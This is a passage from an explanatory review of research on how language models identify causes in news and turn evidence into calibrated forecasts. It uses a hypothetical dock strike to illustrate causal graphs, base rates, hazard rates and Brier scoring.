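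Without these rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.90 and 0.91 on the test questions. The rules raised Claude's score from 0.904 to 0.952, but Karafyllis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules exploit the way this test is built. Someone asking about the dock strike supplies no duplicate options or related questions, so the lower score better indicates what a model can do with a collection of news articles.

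The runner-up judged each option separately, in several stages, and mainly tried to avoid wrong choices. The third-placed team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the task. A team that simply fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, shuffling the options during training, scored 0.88. Systems built around explicit causal or knowledge graphs did not consistently beat these approaches.

Karafyllis and colleagues also looked at what 14 models got wrong on the 400 development questions, which more often had several right answers. For 42 of the questions, no model gave the exact answer. On these, the models chose an average of 1.2 options, although an average of 2.4 were right. In 18 cases they picked one link of a causal chain and left out the rest. In 11 they preferred the most recent cause to the conditions that made the event possible, and in 9 they preferred a dramatic event to a less conspicuous one.

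This is almost the reverse of the post hoc fallacy, since the models were naming too few causes. The scoring encourages that, because leaving out a right option loses at most half a point, while adding a wrong one loses all credit. By contrast, *uir-cis at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models choosing too many options because wrong ones matched the models' priors.

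Missing a cause can make a forecast as wrong as accepting a false one. If the dockworkers walked out over both overtime and staffing, a model that identified only the overtime cut would predict that a deal on overtime would end the strike.

### What newer models still get wrong

None of the 2026 studies repeats the fine-tuning experiment or the backwards stories with current models, so the evidence on whether the old errors persist is indirect. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has three multiple-choice questions for each of 4,145 short passages. The first asks for a cause or effect described in the passage. The second asks what would happen if someone now took a certain action (an intervention), and the third asks what would have happened if the past had been different (a counterfactual). For the dock strike, an intervention question would be what happens if the employers restore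 overtime pay, and a counterfactual question would be whether the workers would have walked out if the employers had never cut it.

To keep models from answering from memory, the team used only causes and effects that three advanced models had seen as unconnected when they didn't have the passage. The results without worked examples were:

| | Cause or effect in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
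|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The models were nearly as good as people at finding causes in a passage. Li and colleagues sorted the mistakes of a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, which got 91% of these questions right. It swapped cause and effect in 14% of its mistakes, or just over 1% of all the questions. More often, in 46% of its mistakes, it chose a true but irrelevant detail from the passage as the cause, such as the street a car was on when its brakes failed.

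On the other two kinds of question, its most common mistake was choosing a statement the passage did not support. A forecaster especially needs to answer intervention questions, such as what an offer on overtime would do. METER's intervention questions are easier than a real forecast, though, because the right answer follows from the passage.

*From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which a model turns a text into a causal graph, drawing arrows only between causes and effects. Events that merely overlap or follow one another stay in the graph with their dates but get no arrow. On the team's own set of difficult questions about time and causes, GPT-5.4 answered 51.3% correctly alone and 70.4% with the system. It answered 63.1% correctly when the system left out the step that turns the model's notes into a consistent graph.

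GPT-5.4 saw the text and the graph together, the combination that had cancelled the benefit for GPT-4o. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues instruct the model to check the graph against the text and correct it before answering. The models and questions also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. The same team trained a much smaller model, with about 8.6 billion parameters, for this task by having it order events causally inside its own network. It reached 75.7%, but GPT-5.4 had no such training. The questions also test other skills, such as working out unstated time limits, so the scores don't show how often a model mistakes sequence for cause.

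A study from September suggests that models can contain information about causes that they fail to give when asked. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, generated pairs of sequences of meaningless symbols, in which a fixed set of rules turned one sequence into the other. When they asked Llama models which sequence had caused which, the answers were right about half the time, no better than a coin toss, even for a model with 70 billion parameters. They then used the probabilities that a model assigns to text. For sequences X and Y, they computed

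S(X→Y) = −log P(X) − log P(Y | X)

where P(X) is the probability the model gives to X, and P(Y | X) is the probability it gives to Y after reading X. They computed S(Y→X) in the same way and took the direction with the lower score, which is the order that the model finds easier to predict. They repeated this with 1,111 random relabellings of the symbols and averaged the scores. With this method, a model of only 3 billion parameters was right 92% of the time.

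The method assumes that one sequence caused the other. It could be used to decide whether the cut caused the walkout or the walkout caused the cut, but not to show that the two were unrelated. It also ignores the meaning of the events, which is most of the evidence a reader of the dock-strike reports has.

A model explaining recent news can still mistake a coincidence for a cause. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to match news articles with price changes on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as a rough probability of the event. In one case, the price of a contract on a Japanese interest-rate increase rose from 0.69 to 0.84. The model linked the rise to a plausible cause, an article published just before it about the central bank considering an increase.

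In another case, a contract on the cryptocurrency Ethereum reaching $6,000 fell from 0.32 to 0.23 and later recovered. The model attributed much of this movement to an article reporting that Ethereum's price was flat. It often named the same article as the cause of both rises and falls in other Ethereum contracts. The paper presents these as individual cases, so they don't show how common such false matches are. If the same article can account for both a rise and a fall, it gives a forecaster no reason to expect one over the other.

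## Carrying events forward to an outcome

A model explains the walkout, which has already happened, by picking among earlier events. Forecasting the end of the strike requires reasoning from events that could lead to several outcomes. For example, the naming of a mediator could lead to a deal within a week or to another rejected offer.

Much of what a settlement needs hasn't happened yet. The four reports mention no offer from the new mediator, so as far as a reader can tell, the workers have nothing to vote on. People also react to the news, so if the supermarket chain's warning pushes the employers to settle, the shortages won't happen. Events that no reporter knows about, such as private talks, could also end the strike tomorrow.

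These are the main paths from 11 March:

| Path | What it would require | Strike on 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Mediated deal | Talks, an offer, a vote in favour and a return to work, all within 20 days | Over |
| Employers back down | They restore overtime pay, and the workers want nothing more | Over |
| Outside order | A court or the government can order the workers back, does so, and they obey | Over |
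| Workers give up | Their money runs out before the end of the month | Over |
| Rejected offer | An offer, and a majority against it, as in 2024 | Still running |
| Stalled talks | Both sides can afford to wait | Still running |
| Late deal | An agreement, but a vote or a return to work in April | Still running |
| Wider dispute | A new grievance, such as layoffs | Still running |

The mediated deal and the late deal can have the same causes and differ only in how long they take. So a model could analyze the whole dispute correctly and still get the forecast wrong.

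Questions about consequences are harder for models even when a passage settles the answer, as the METER test showed.

### Typical sequences of events

One way to predict an outcome is to ask what usually happens next. In 1975 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people understand everyday situations through scripts, which are standard sequences of events. In a restaurant script, a customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves. A program with this script can infer that a customer who ordered and paid also ate, even if the story doesn't mention it. A strike script might run from a grievance to a walkout, talks, an offer, a vote and a return to work.

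Researchers at first wrote scripts by hand. In 2008 Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky had a program learn them from newspaper text by counting which verbs tended to share a participant. For example, the same person often appears as the object of "arrest", "charge" and "convict", so those verbs form a chain. To test the chains, Chambers and Jurafsky introduced the narrative cloze, in which the program ranks candidates for an event removed from a chain.

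Later versions often offer a fixed set of events to choose from. *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (Koupaee, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses one such test to compare GPT-4 with three smaller models that some of the same researchers had trained on event sequences for a 2023 paper. The trained models chose the right event 46% to 50% of the time. GPT-4, with one worked example, did so 13% of the time from the list of events alone and 38% when it also had the surrounding text. When it first drew a causal graph, these figures rose to 55% and 61%. To save money, the team used only a tenth of the original test questions.

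Scripts are useful because they supply steps that nobody has reported yet. No report of the dock strike mentions a coming vote, but a model that has learned how strikes usually end will predict one and allow time for it.

However, a script gives neither dates nor frequencies. Nearly every strike script ends with a return to work, but that doesn't help predict whether a particular strike will end by 31 March. Whether an event is typical may also depend on details that the script leaves out. Koupaee and colleagues give the example of people leaving a flooded area, which is normal in a severe flood but not in a minor one. The cloze test doesn't measure foresight either, because the missing event has already happened and the reporter who wrote the text may have known how the story ended.

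### Databases of coded events

Forecasters of international politics often work from databases that reduce news reports to short records. Two of the best known are ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) and GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone). Each record gives the date, the actor, the type of action, and its target.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAI*, used GDELT to test language models on relations between countries. They write an event as

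(t, s, r, o)

where t is the date, s the country that acts, r the kind of action and o the other country. For example, (2023-11-03, AUS, 036, CHN) means that on 3 November 2023 Australia's leader announced a planned visit to China. The code 036 stands for expressing an intent to meet or negotiate. It belongs to a scheme with 20 broad kinds of action, each divided into finer ones. A forecasting question leaves the action blank and sets the date l days ahead:

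(t + l, s, ?, o)

The model has to list every kind of action that s will take toward o on that day.

The test has 705 questions from November 2023. To answer them, a model could search about 59,000 distinct events and 297,000 news articles from that year, up to the day before the forecast period. These are the F1 scores for the model's lists, out of 100:

| What the model could use | F1, broad kinds of action | F1, finer kinds |
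|---|---|---|
| Nothing, answering directly | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| Nothing, reasoning step by step | 26.7 | 10.5 |
| News articles | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| Event records | 41.4 | 26.9 |
| Both | 44.2 | 29.6 |

The model was GPT-3.5, according to the description of the experiment, although the introduction to *MIRAI* credits the best score to GPT-4o.

Event records helped far more than articles. One possible reason is that countries tend to keep treating each other the same way, and a list of records makes the pattern easy to see. Another is that the records use the same codes as the answers, whereas a model reading an article must first translate the story into codes. The scores alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

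One of the failures suggests that the pattern does matter. The model was asked how Australia would act toward China on 18 November 2023. It forecast diplomatic cooperation because the Australian leader had just visited China and agreed to ease tensions. Australia instead kept criticising and accusing China, as it had for a long time. Ye and colleagues say the model erred because it relied too much on recent news. A model could make the same mistake with the dock strike if it treated the naming of a mediator as a sign that the dispute was nearly over.

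Coded records leave out much of what a strike forecast needs. A record could show that dockworkers struck against their employers on 1 March, but not that the dispute was over overtime pay. *MIRAI* would not include the strike, since it keeps only events between countries. Its questions also cover only events with at least 100 mentions a day, a threshold the team set to reduce errors in the records.

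### Searching for causes of a proposed outcome

Another method starts from a possible outcome and looks for events that could cause it. Shi, Xue and colleagues (2023) describe such a system in *Language Models Can Improve Event Prediction by Few-Shot Abductive Reasoning*. Abductive reasoning means looking for the most plausible explanation of an observation. The SemEval questions about direct causes also require it, but they ask for the cause of an event that has happened, while this system looks for causes of an event that is only proposed.

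The system works in four steps:

1. A statistical model proposes the next event. For each type of event k, it estimates a rate λ_k(t), which measures how readily an event of that type would occur at time t given everything so far. The types with the highest rates become candidates.
2. A language model such as GPT-3.5 reads ten worked examples and then suggests four or five possible causes for each candidate. In one of the examples, the event is a German appeal about a green project, and one of the causes is Europe reducing its relations with Russia two days earlier.
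3. A search program finds the real past events that most resemble these imagined causes.
4. A ranking model, trained on past events, judges how well the real events support each candidate.

The ranking model's score is

s(t, k) = exp(c((t, k), e(t, k)))

where e(t, k) is the set of real events that the search found and c measures how well they fit with an event of type k at time t. The candidate with the highest score becomes the prediction.

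Suppose one candidate is that the dockworkers return to work on 25 March. The language model might generate an account in which a mediator made an offer and the workers voted for it. The search would probably find that the mediator was named, which fits this account. It would also find the 2024 vote, which matches the vote in the account except in its result. The ranking model would have to treat the 2024 vote as evidence against the candidate.

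Shi and colleagues tested the system on events from GDELT and ICEWS and on Amazon product reviews, training it on earlier dates and testing it on later ones. It predicted events significantly better than the statistical models alone. One advantage is that hypothetical causes count only if the search finds similar events in the record. The search can also find an old event that a forecaster who read only the latest news would miss.

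But the language model only considers outcomes that the statistical model proposes, so the system could miss an unusual ending. A model can also often find support for opposite outcomes. If the candidate were a strike that lasts into April, it could generate a rejected offer and find the same 2024 vote as support. Scoring the candidates against each other helps, but the system returns the top candidate rather than a probability.

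### Four experts and a causal graph

Koupaee and colleagues first have a model draw a causal graph of the events in an article, then check whether the outcome has a place in it. To draw the graph, they run four copies of the same model as "experts", each with instructions to look for causes in a different way:

| Expert | What it looks for | Example from the dock strike |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | One event comes before the other | The overtime cut came before the walkout |
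| Discourse | The same person or thing takes part in both | The dockworkers lost pay and then walked out |
| Precondition | The second event would be unlikely without the first | Without the cut, there might have been no walkout |
| Commonsense | An unstated fact connects the two | Dockworkers may depend on overtime to pay their bills |

The experts first list causal links independently. Each one then reads the others' lists and arguments, responds to them and revises its own list. They repeat this for up to three rounds, stopping early if they all agree, which happened in about a quarter of cases. Finally, another copy of the model acts as a judge and decides the final list.

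To see whether the graphs were right, the team used CRAB, the dataset of news events in which people rated causal links from 0 to 100. They counted ratings above 50 as causal. They also added each causal pair in reverse order as a non-causal pair, so a model had to get the direction right. Their main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of causal pairs found + share of non-causal pairs rejected) / 2

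A model that called every pair causal would score 50%. The averages over all the graphs were:

| Method | Llama 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the whole graph at once | 63.1% | 70.9% |
| Asking about each pair separately | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Four experts without discussion | 71.2% | 74.9% |
| Four experts with discussion | 73.7% | 79.3% |

Both the roles and the discussion helped. When several copies of GPT-4o discussed the links without special roles, they scored 75.4%. Removing any one expert from the full discussion lowered the score by less than two points. A single copy that considered only timing scored a surprisingly high 76.5%, so a simple instruction about order brings much of the benefit. The full discussion costs about 35 cents per article, compared with less than a cent for asking directly.

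Discussion can also lead to worse answers. In a sample of the debates, two thirds of the precondition expert's changes of answer were mistakes. In another debate, about the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, three experts concluded that a rush of withdrawals had caused the collapse, while the commonsense expert insisted that the collapse had caused the withdrawals. The answer key marks the commonsense expert as correct, and the paper presents the case as one in which the right expert failed to persuade the others. But according to the article, the bank failed after the rush and couldn't cope with the withdrawals, so the majority seems to have been right. If other labels are as doubtful, small differences between the scores mean little.

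For forecasting, GPT-4 lists the events in the articles and builds the graph. It then considers which of those events could cause the outcome in question and which could result from it. The system answers yes if the outcome fits at the end of a chain, with causes but no effects, and no if the model finds no place for it.

The team tried this on a quarter of the FORECASTQA data, using only yes-or-no questions. Each question came with ten articles, which a program had shortened to two sentences each:

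| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 51.3% |
| GPT-4, asked for a causal chain after one worked example | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 with the causal graph | 62.7% |
| BERT base, fine-tuned on the dataset | 63.1% |
| BERT large, fine-tuned on the dataset | 67.4% |
| People | 74.6% |

The graph raised GPT-4's accuracy from roughly that of a coin toss to nearly that of BERT, a much older and smaller language model. But BERT, unlike GPT-4, had been trained on questions from the same dataset. The BERT scores come from Jin and colleagues' original study, which used a similar but not identical setup. The questions are also about 2019, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of the outcomes. The benefit may not carry over to other tests, since Chi and colleagues found that graphs did not raise accuracy on *WORLDREASONER*.

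### Whether an outcome that fits is likely

Koupaee and colleagues treat an event as likely if the model can place it in the graph. For the dock strike, that would make both answers likely, even though only one can happen. Naming a mediator could lead to an offer. The dockworkers could then vote for it and return to work by 31 March, or they could equally vote against it and stay on strike into April.

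An outcome's place in the graph therefore shows that it is possible, given the causal relations the model has learned. This helps when the outcome would require something that the articles rule out or give no reason to expect. It helps less when several outcomes have plausible causes, as they do in most questions worth forecasting.

Some of the system's mistakes are of this kind. For an outbreak of eye infections, it put "scientists invent drug" at the end of a chain about investigators looking for the cause. An outbreak can lead to a new drug, but few do. The paper instead attributes the error to an event description that combined the outbreak with the withdrawal of a contact lens solution.

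The graph also has no measure of link strength, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Placing an outcome in the graph does not involve checking how long each step would take, so a late deal would fit in the same place as a timely one.

A good explanation can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. In an early trial, people disagreed widely about whether events were likely. When the team attached a causal chain to each event, people found the judgments easier and agreed more. The chains may have drawn attention to the right evidence, but the trial can't rule out that people were judging how sensible the chain was instead of how probable the event was.

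### Weighing chains for and against

CHAIN, the system that follows chains of causes to an outcome, comes closer to measuring likelihood because it weighs each chain and counts evidence for and against the outcome. Liu and colleagues adjust the strength of each link for how old the evidence is and how close it is to the outcome. They then multiply these strengths to score the chain, so each extra link tends to lower the score.

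Evidence that is causally close to the outcome loses weight more slowly with age. Leaving aside a small bonus for repeated reports, evidence that is D days old and d links from the outcome gets a recency weight of

D^(−d/8)

for d up to 4, after which the weight stays at 1/√D. On 11 March, the report of the 2024 vote is 668 days old. One link from the outcome, it would still have a weight of 0.44, but four links away it would have only 0.04.

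CHAIN then combines the chains on each side with a rule called noisy-OR:

p⁺ = 1 − (1 − Φ₁)(1 − Φ₂)…

Here Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the scores of the chains in favour of the outcome. The same rule gives p⁻ for the chains against. Suppose that two chains favour an end to the strike by 31 March, one through the mediator with a score of 0.5 and one through pressure from customers with a score of 0.4. A chain through a rejected offer counts against it, also with 0.4. Then p⁺ is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and p⁻ is 0.4. The odds in favour are

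[(1 + p⁺) / (1 − p⁺)] ÷ [(1 + p⁻) / (1 − p⁻)] = 5.67 ÷ 2.33 = 2.43

which makes a probability of 71%. With no evidence on either side, the formula gives 50%.

The final forecast blends the chains' estimate with the language model's own. The chains get more weight, up to 60%, when they are numerous, strong and balanced between the two sides. In this example they would get about 35%, so if the model's own estimate were 45%, the final forecast would be 54%.

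Liu and colleagues tested CHAIN on 128 questions from each of eight datasets. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the averages were as follows. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better:

| Method | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One direct forecast | 0.235 | 60.3% |
| Average of five direct forecasts | 0.231 | 60.8% |
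| CHAIN | 0.199 | 70.0% |

CHAIN uses about five calls to the language model per question, but the second row shows that the extra calls alone don't explain the improvement. However, CHAIN's calls involve nearly five times as much text. The average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred also fell, from about 15 percentage points for one direct forecast to 8 for CHAIN.

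The causal chains can't explain all of this, because the system found none for 49% of the questions. For those questions, it used only the language model's estimate, though the model still had other evidence from the graph to read.

In further experiments, the team reversed every arrow in the graph and accuracy fell by 5.4 points, so the direction of cause and effect mattered. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the links, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, even though those strengths are supposed to separate likely chains from merely possible ones. One possible explanation is that the instructions for building the graph define a link's strength as how directly the text supports it, not as a forecast probability. An article can state clearly that offers lead to settlements without indicating how often they do.

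CHAIN's advantage over other systems also shrank when every system could search documents on the right subject. On four datasets, CHAIN then got 63.1% of questions right and HyperGraphRAG, which retrieves evidence from a graph without following causal chains, got 62.7%. Each dataset's collection had only 9 to 12 documents, so neither system had much to search.

Noisy-OR can produce overconfident forecasts because it treats the chains as independent. Ten chains that each score only 0.3 would together give 97%. In one of the paper's examples, the question was whether IBM would launch a product called "Sovereign Core" by 28 February 2026. CHAIN found 34 chains in favour and 5 against, and the formula gave 99.999%. Many of those chains presumably came from the same few developments at IBM. The limit on the chains' weight brought the forecast down to 84%. IBM did launch the product, but one success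 can't show whether a forecast of 99.999% was justified.

### Naming the facts that a forecast turns on

A forecaster who can't predict how events will unfold may still be able to say what the outcome depends on. For the dock strike, that might be whether the employers will offer to restore overtime pay. A user who knew this would know what to find out next.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can predict the cruxes of their own forecasts. They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. To find the cruxes, they had a model forecast the same event many times, then had a model compare the forecasts in pairs and list the facts on which each pair differed. Separately, they asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing the forecasts.

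The study, from October 2026, covers 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. For each one, the team pooled up to 25 predicted cruxes with up to 25 from the actual forecasts and grouped those that asked about the same thing. They then measured what share of the groups contained both kinds. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random and measured again:

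| | Groups with both kinds | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The real overlap between the two lists was far lower than the shuffled overlap, which indicates that the lists did not cover the same ground. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, the model predicted that free throws might be a crux, but one of the facts its forecasts disagreed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

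Vague predictions explain only part of the gap. For the basketball games, asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third, but only because the baseline fell while the overlap stayed at about 17%. Cruxes extracted from a single finished forecast came closer, but for the basketball games they included only 29% of the cruxes found by comparing many forecasts.

The basketball results are stronger evidence than the Metaculus results, because the model predicting the cruxes had the same scouting reports that the forecasts were based on. For Metaculus events it had only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. The main models were small, such as GPT-5.4-nano, although three open models from other families showed a gap in the same direction. Reber and colleagues also weight every crux equally, so missing a detail about turnovers counts as much as missing a fact that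 would have reversed the forecast.

They cite one test that does measure importance, CruxBench, which scores a model's crux question by how far the answer moves the price on a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, only slightly more than the 0.007 bits scored by a baseline that picks the time of the answer at random.

A crux in this sense is a point on which the forecasts differ, but the real outcome may depend on something else. If every forecast of the dock strike assumed that the workers would accept an offer on overtime, comparing the forecasts would not reveal that assumption, even though the 2024 vote is a reason to doubt it.

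## Turning evidence into a probability by a deadline

To estimate the probability that the dock strike ends in a deal by 31 March, a forecaster needs to know how often similar strikes end within a given time, how this one differs, and how many days are left. Knowing what a deal depends on isn't enough, because a plausible path to one could exist whether the probability is 20% or 80%.

### Starting from a base rate

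A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Suppose a forecaster finds records of earlier port strikes that lasted more than ten days. After their tenth day, these strikes ran for a combined 500 days, and 20 of them ended. A strike that has passed its tenth day then has a 20/500, or 4%, chance of ending each day. The count should include strikes that were still running when the records stopped. They add days but no endings, so leaving them out would make strikes look shorter than they are.

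The rate depends on which cases the forecaster treats as comparable. Including one-day walkouts would make the rate too high for a strike that has already lasted eleven days. Using only strikes by these same dockworkers would leave one case, the 2024 strike.

Specific evidence then moves the estimate up or down. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts whether announced mergers will go through. About 84% of the deals in the paper's data closed on the announced terms, and the team instructs the model to start from such frequencies before weighing the details. To see how the system used evidence, the team added invented news to one deal. The forecast was 82% without the news, 54% when a major shareholder opposed the deal and 91% when the buyer raised its offer by 10%. Each change was in the sensible direction,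 but nobody can check its size against an outcome because the news was invented.

In the dock strike, the main new evidence is the mediator. A forecaster might raise the daily chance from 4% to 5% because of this, but should first check whether the 4% already includes the effect of mediators. If most of the earlier strikes also had mediators by their second week, raising the rate would count the same evidence twice.

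### The chance over 20 days

There are 20 days from 12 to 31 March. At a daily chance of 4%, the strike has a 96% chance of continuing through any one day, and it must continue through all 20 for the question to resolve to no. So the chance that it ends in time is

1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 56%

With the mediator, it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

If a week passes with no settlement, 13 days remain on the evening of 18 March. The chance is then 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%, which is 15 points lower even though nothing bad has happened. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a method for studying prediction markets, states the general rule that if an event must happen by a deadline and no news arrives, its probability can only stay level or fall until the event happens.

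Silence can also be evidence about the daily chance itself. Suppose the forecaster can't tell whether the talks are going well, with an 8% daily chance of a settlement, or badly, with a 2% chance. On 11 March, both seem equally likely, so the chance of a settlement by the deadline is the average of 81% and 33%, about 57%. A week without a settlement is more likely if the talks are going badly (87%) than if they are going well (56%). After such a week, the chance that they are going well falls to 39%, and the forecast drops to 40%, whereas the shorter time alone would have lowered it only to 45%.

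### When the daily chance is not constant

The simple calculation assumes that the strike is equally likely to end on any day, however long it has lasted. This is called a constant hazard rate in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) compares it to radioactive decay, where the median time remaining is the same from any starting point. At 4% a day, half of all such strikes would end within 17 days, and half of the rest within another 17.

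Real strikes may not behave like this. The daily chance could rise as the workers run out of money. It could also fall among the strikes that remain, if the easy disputes settle first.

*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) tested the assumption of a constant rate on questions with deadlines from the prediction market Polymarket. A constant rate fitted the waiting times adequately for 18 military and geopolitical events, but not for 16 regulatory decisions. Some of those decisions were scheduled announcements that came within two days, while others followed formal deliberations of 30 to 170 days, and a single rate described neither group. With so few events, the test could easily miss a moderate departure from a constant rate. The sample also included only events that happened by their deadlines, so the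 fitted rates are too high for a forecaster who doesn't yet know whether an event will happen.

A scheduled vote shows how badly a constant rate can mislead. Suppose the union announces on 12 March that the workers will vote on a final offer on the 27th. Assume that nothing else can end the strike before April, that workers accept such offers 55% of the time, and that they would return to work at once. The probability is then 55% on 12 March and still 55% on the evening of the 26th, because silence before a scheduled vote reveals nothing. A constant 5% a day would give 23% that evening. A court date can have the same effect. The more general formula gives each day its own chance, h:

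1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h₂₀)

With the vote, h is 0.55 on 27 March and zero on every other day.

The forecast also depends on the wording of the question. Nechepurenko describes a market on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. A US rescue operation entered the country on 3 April, but traders doubted that it counted, and the price fell almost to zero. The market resolved to yes on 9 April. If half the dockworkers went back to work on 30 March, forecasters would face a similar doubt about whether the strike had ended.

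### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the strike ends on 24 March, the 64% forecast scores (0.64 − 1)², or 0.13. If the strike is still running after 31 March, the same forecast scores 0.41. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Some researchers add up the squared differences for every possible answer. The forecast gave 64% to "yes" and 36% to "no", and each was off by 0.36, so the total is 0.26. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) scores one outcome, while *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up all of them because many of its questions have more than two answers. A score of 0.26 would be poor if only one outcome were scored, but good if all of them were added up.

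The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. For a strike with a 64% chance of ending, stating 64% gives an average score of 0.23, and stating 90% gives 0.30. But if this one strike does end, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 and looks far better than the honest one. Only many forecasts together can show which forecaster is better.

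Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance will happen. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the forecasts into ten bins by probability. In each bin they compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened, then average the gaps across bins, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

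Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose three forecasters each assess the same 100 strikes, half of which end by their deadlines:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every strike | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for 50 strikes, of which 40 end, and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 end | 0.16 |
| C | 95% and 5% for the same two groups | 0.18 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A can't tell one strike from another. C separates the strikes as well as B does and is overconfident. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test for forecasting programs, uses a formula from 1973 that splits the score into these parts:

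Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies. For C, uncertainty minus resolution plus calibration error is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.18. Adjusting the probabilities could turn C into B, but not A into B.

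Even strong models can forecast less accurately than a fixed base rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gave several models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, of which 40% resolved to yes. Answering 40% every time would give a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that score, by about 6%. Every model was overconfident. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was the worst calibrated, with an average gap of 39.5 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

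### Where the largest errors come from

Jajal and colleagues examined the 100 worst forecasts that their merger system made for a test set of 404 large deals. They had GPT-5 assign each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Missing, stale or incorrect context | 60 |
| A signal in the documents that the model underweighted | 20 |
| The right risks but the wrong probability | 17 |
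| A shock that the model could not have foreseen | 3 |
| A fact that the model made up | 0 |

In one case, the system gave a deal an 81% chance and it failed. The documents had left out a shareholder who held more than 30% of the stock and could block the deal. In another, the system gave a 20% chance to a deal that went through, because its documents covered a bid that lapsed in 2019 but not the live offer of 2025. A forecast of the dock strike could fail in the same way if the search returned documents about the 2024 dispute and missed those about the new mediator.

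These counts probably overstate the share of errors that come from missing context. The team turned off web search to keep out later information, so the system had more gaps than it would in ordinary use. Choosing the largest errors also favours cases in which one missing fact reversed the forecast. A system that gives 75% when it should give 65% makes small errors on many deals, few of which would appear among the worst 100. The sorting also relies on one model's judgement.

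*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) also found that context matters a great deal. It tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, on questions with short answers such as a name. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% when they didn't. It was also overconfident. Answers it gave a 93% chance were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right 44% of the time.

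A model's own memory can also supply bad evidence. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to recall the outcomes of 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024. The models then forecast 1,350 open questions without any documents. For each forecast, the team checked whether the model had correctly recalled the outcomes of the ten most similar past questions.

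False memories were more strongly associated with worse forecasts than missing memories were. For each of the ten past questions that a model remembered with the wrong outcome, its forecast error was about 0.020 higher than if it had remembered the right outcome but got details wrong. For each question it did not remember at all, the error was about 0.007 higher than in that same case. For example, a model that falsely remembered the dockworkers accepting the mediator's offer in 2024 might expect a quick deal now.

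Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that poor coverage of a subject in the training data could cause both false memories and bad forecasts, so the study does not establish that the false memories cause the bad forecasts. Because the open questions had no outcomes yet, the researchers also measured error as the squared distance from the market price, which can be wrong.

### Training on resolved outcomes

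Developers can train a model on questions whose outcomes are already known. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, this way on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news. For each question, the model received only information from before the question date and produced four forecasts, each with its own reasoning. A program scored the forecasts against the outcome, without grading the reasoning. Training then made the model more likely to produce forecasts like those that scored above the average of the four, and less likely to produce forecasts like the others.

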